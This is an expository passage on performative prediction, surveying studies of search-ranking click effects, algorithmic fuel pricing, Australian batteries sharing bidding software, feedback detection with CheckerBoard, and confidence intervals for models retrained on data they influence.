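Search engines respond to a new model within seconds, and researchers can randomise what users see. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, gave 85 people a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results before the page appeared. It chose the arrangement at random for each search. The study collected about 57,000 clicks over five months, of which about 45,600 were usable, nearly all on Google.

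Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points. On pages where Google showed a shopping box, adverts, boxes and a one-place drop together took away 66% of the top result's clicks. The researchers had in mind the antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

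They used these figures to measure *performative power*, a concept from *Performative Power* (2022). It is the largest average change in users' outcomes that a platform could cause by replacing its current action a₀ with another action a from a given set:

PP = the largest value, over all a in the set, of the average of |z(a₀) − z(a)|

Here z(a) is a user's outcome under action a. If the outcome is whether the user clicks Google's top result, swapping that result with the second shows that Google's performative power is at least 0.19, and swapping it with the third shows that it is at least 0.27. These are lower bounds because Google could rearrange the page in many other ways. *Performative Power* had derived a much smaller bound for search adverts from existing data. An advert got 0.0048 more clicks per display in the first slot than in the second, a 21% increase.

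Performative power measures the total effect of switching actions, while the sensitivity ε measures the effect per unit of change in the model. In a ranking, ε can be unbounded even if performative power is modest, because a tiny change in the model is enough to swap two results with almost equal scores and move a large share of the clicks. This is firmer evidence of a jump than the Wisconsin data provide, though here too the jumps may average out over millions of searches.

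In the experiment, whichever result the extension put first also got the most clicks on average. An engine that ranked results by raw clicks would therefore have kept any of the orders tested, which is close to an echo chamber. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of these orders as close to performatively stable. Comparing them is possible only if someone sometimes changes the order. Google's own order still seemed to be the best, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

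The extension assigned arrangements at random, so the arrangement caused the difference in clicks. The researchers had recruited the participants personally, but the European Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place drop in British data. No search engine was retrained on the altered clicks, so the experiment measures only one step of the feedback loop.

It also assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect anyone's other searches. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that such experiments bound performative power only if users don't influence one another. This condition is plausible for search, but it doesn't hold for traffic. A navigation app might save 1% of its users ten minutes by sending them down a side road, but the road would jam if the app sent everyone that way.

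### Pricing software at fuel stations

Fuel stations influence one another, and in Germany they have to publish their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the German market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce when they adopt it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

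A station might adopt software because its market is already changing, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, and used only this predicted adoption to estimate the effect on margins. In a 2023 summary with the same title, Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations without local competitors saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted, and then by almost 40%. Stations in those markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise.

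Margins didn't rise at stations without competitors, as they should have if the software only forecast demand better. The increase elsewhere therefore probably comes from how stations respond to each other. This assumes that brands didn't change anything else at the same time, such as their general pricing policy. The design also can't show whether rivals used the same software. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since a 2020 working paper by Assad and others had estimated increases of 9% on average and 28% for pairs of adopters.

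Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, uses Swedish data for 2021–2023 that record which station used which algorithm and when, so there was no need to infer adoption. Only a handful of stations used AI. Their margins were on average somewhat lower than before, although they charged relatively more in the afternoon, when demand peaks. This fits the German finding. With so few adopters, most AI stations presumably faced rivals without AI, and partial adoption didn't raise margins in Germany either.

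### Batteries that share bidding software

In Australia's electricity market one can see which firms share software. Large batteries store power when it is cheap and sell it in the evening, and software submits their bids every five minutes. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose software is known. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, asked whether batteries with different owners but the same software really compete. The test has three steps:

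1. Estimate what the stored energy would be worth to the battery later, since a battery may have good reason to wait.
2. Take the power that the battery offered above the market price, lower the offer until it would sell, and recalculate the market's prices and sales.
3. See whether the owner would have earned more. If so, see whether the bid makes sense once one also counts the profits of other owners' batteries on the same software, with a weight λ between 0 and 1.

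A battery run only for its owner has λ = 0. Where one provider controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity near the market price, the estimated λ was close to 1, as if the separate owners were maximising their joint profit. Below that range there was no sign of joint profit maximisation in the test, and above it there were too few separate owners to test.

The result seems to be specific to shared software. Eschenbaum repeated the test with 500 artificial groups of batteries on different software, matched for number and size, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did. Hindsight is also an unlikely explanation, because the effect came from bids revised within fifteen minutes of delivery, when price forecasts are accurate. But Eschenbaum didn't examine the software itself, so the study can't show whether a provider's program was built to weigh its clients'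 profits, learned to do so, or produces the same bids for another reason.

In the theory of several learners, batteries on one system behave more like a single learner with their combined influence than like rivals, so counting the owners would give the wrong number of learners. The harm is a steady overcharge rather than instability, and so far it is small. Eschenbaum estimates it at about $5.5 million a year, holding all other bids fixed.

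Deployed agents can also affect each other by communicating, without any retraining.

### Detecting whether the model causes the drift

These studies looked back over months or years of data, but an operator would like to know sooner whether its own model is changing the data. Ordinary drift detectors detect changes in data but don't identify the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* proposes CheckerBoard, a method that looks for the cause by experiment.

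For a fraud detector that sees the size of each payment, CheckerBoard divides the range of sizes into bands and labels them alternately "fraud" and "not fraud", whatever the payments in them look like. After a set number of payments, it swaps the labels. If fraudsters avoid whatever gets flagged, payments become rarer in the bands currently labelled "fraud", and the pattern reverses after each swap. Changes caused by a recession or a holiday would not be expected to follow the swaps. The method compares how common cases are at the start and end of each period between swaps, separately for correct and incorrect labels, and applies a standard statistical test to the difference.

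In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the method detected feedback more reliably when the labels stayed in place longer, because the reaction had more time to build up. It usually missed weak feedback when these periods were short. The bands also had to be wide, because if people respond by moving into a neighbouring band, they receive the opposite label there and the effect cancels out.

The researchers set the test's significance level at 1%, but it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs without feedback, depending on the experiment. They call these results promising, but a 20% false alarm rate is high for an operator who would stop retraining after an alarm. The researchers also warn that ordinary drift can hide the model's effect on the data.

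The greater obstacle is that the method has to make arbitrary predictions. These can be combined with the real model's predictions, but the method detects less as the real model's share grows. A video site might accept some arbitrary recommendations, but a hospital could hardly assign risk scores in a checkerboard pattern.

### How uncertainty builds up over retraining

To predict whether retraining will settle, a learner that has detected feedback also needs to know how strongly each model affects the next one and how far to trust its estimates. The 2025 version of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* was the first to provide confidence regions for models retrained on data they influenced.

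Let θ̂ₜ be the model the learner actually has after t rounds, and θₜ the model it would have with unlimited data in every round. As before, G(θ) is the best model for the data that θ produces. The error in the next round has two parts:

θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁ = [θ̂ₜ₊₁ − G(θ̂ₜ)] + [G(θ̂ₜ) − G(θₜ)]

The first bracket is the usual sampling error. The second is inherited: the last model was slightly off, so it produced slightly different data. With a single parameter, let s² be the variance due to one round's sampling and g the slope of G, which says how much of a change in one model carries over to the next. The variance V of the error then follows

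Vₜ₊₁ = s² + g²Vₜ

and levels off at s²/(1 − g²). A textbook 95% interval includes only s². The table shows how often it would contain the right value after many rounds.

| Slope g | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 61% |

Textbook confidence intervals are most misleading when feedback is strong and retraining is closest to failing. The November 2026 version of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* found this overconfidence in experiments, including one on a language-model system whose router determines which responses are sampled and is then updated on those responses. The textbook intervals contained the best model for the latest data about as often as they should have, but contained the stable model far less often. An interval for the stable model must also account for how far retraining still is from reaching it.

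To estimate g, the learner deploys slightly altered copies of its model alongside the current one, changing one parameter at a time, and compares the resulting data. For example, a retailer could charge slightly different prices in different towns. The 2025 version assumes that such policies have few parameters, because each parameter needs its own altered copy.

Measuring feedback from a small change to a model takes a lot of data. In the earlier coin example, where the true ε was 0.2, suppose a learner compares models with θ = 0.25 and θ = 0.35. Measuring ε with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 15,000 tosses under each model. If the two values of θ differ by only 0.01, the same precision takes 100 times as many tosses. A large website could collect that much data in a day, but Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade and would have waited almost five years for the outcomes.

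If labelled outcomes are scarce, the learner can use another model's predictions for the unlabelled cases and correct those predictions with the labelled cases. This technique is called prediction-powered inference, and both versions of the paper extend it to retraining.

The method has two weaknesses as a warning system. The theorems behind the confidence regions assume that the contraction factor ρ is below 1, which is what an operator would want to check. Using the altered models also shows only how the population responds near the current model, so it would miss a cut-off slightly further away, beyond which the population reacts quite differently.

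### Changing people while learning about them

A company may test a model on some of its users before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how well the test predicts performance after release if both groups react to the model. In the worst case, the test users' reactions confirm the model's forecasts, while everyone else's contradict them.

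Suppose a yes-or-no forecast would be wrong for 30% of people if nobody reacted, but 10% of people change their outcome in response to it. If every change among the test users makes a wrong forecast right, the company sees an error of 20%. If every change after release makes a right forecast wrong, the error rises to 40%. A larger test wouldn't close this gap, because the gap comes from people's reactions, not from sampling. If only 1% of people reacted, the gap would be at most two points.

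Rodemann and colleagues identify a trade-off: the more a model changes people, the less we can guarantee from its data about how it will perform elsewhere. They illustrate this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. Job centres can use a model to predict who is likely to stay unemployed and offer those people training, which helps them find work if the training is effective. As the job centres assign more people to training, the bound on the gap between the model's error in the sample and its error in the population grows.

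In this illustration, the bound on the worst-case error grows, but the actual error may grow much less or not at all. Job training is a fairly benign example, because there is little reason to expect it to help people in the test region and harm people elsewhere. Rodemann and colleagues also prove that retraining on a sample that has already reacted can improve the guarantee.

The trade-off doesn't rule out deploying altered models in order to learn, because small, randomised alterations leave a comparison group. There is no such group when everyone reacts strongly. If all of Wisconsin's high-risk pupils receive help that works, for example, researchers can't tell from later records how they would have done without it.

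### What one learner's logs cannot separate

Each of these measurements is harder with several learners. In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) extend the confidence regions to any number of learners who retrain in every round, under the joint contraction condition of Narang and colleagues. Each learner inherits errors from the others' models as well as from its own last one, because all the models affect its data. To estimate a Nash equilibrium, the method first fits a formula for how each learner's data depend on everyone's models, then calculates the equilibrium from it. Fitting that formula requires knowing which models the other learners deployed, and a bank or fuel station usually doesn't know this about its rivals.

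Without that knowledge, very different explanations can fit a learner's own records. Suppose one of the learners in the earlier example, where each predicts the last outcome, has the following log.

| Round | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 |

Every outcome is 10 more than the prediction, which has three possible explanations. There may be five learners, each adding 0.2 times its prediction to a base of 10. There may be only this learner, with an influence of 1. Or the outcome may be rising by 10 a round for outside reasons, with no feedback. More rounds of the same kind wouldn't show which one is right, because all three would keep producing the same numbers.

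The learner can tell them apart only by doing something different. Suppose it stops retraining and predicts 20 from then on.

| Explanation | Outcome in round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five learners, the others still retraining | 38 | 44.4 | approaches 70 |
| One learner with an influence of 1 | 30 | 30 | stays at 30 |
| Outside trend | 40 | 50 | keeps rising |

One round is enough to recognise the single learner. Distinguishing four rivals from an outside trend takes longer, since 38 and 40 are hard to tell apart in noisy data. It also requires the rivals to keep retraining as before. If they notice the change and stop too, the outcome settles because all of them have stopped.

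A learner can estimate its own influence more cleanly by randomising its predictions, because the random changes are unrelated to what the other learners do. In the five-learner case this estimate would be 0.2, which looks safe even though the group has no equilibrium. Regression on the raw log gives a slope of 1, which overstates the learner's own influence but is the right number for forecasting the group's path as long as all the learners move together. The learner needs both numbers, because the 0.2 measures how much it could change that path by itself.

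The learners could map who influences whom if they all randomised independently and shared records of what they changed. Competitors may refuse, and sharing can have side effects. In July 2025, a reform in Australia made public how much energy the batteries in each region had stored. Eschenbaum found that batteries then timed their charging and selling better, but also that bids from batteries using the same software became more alike.
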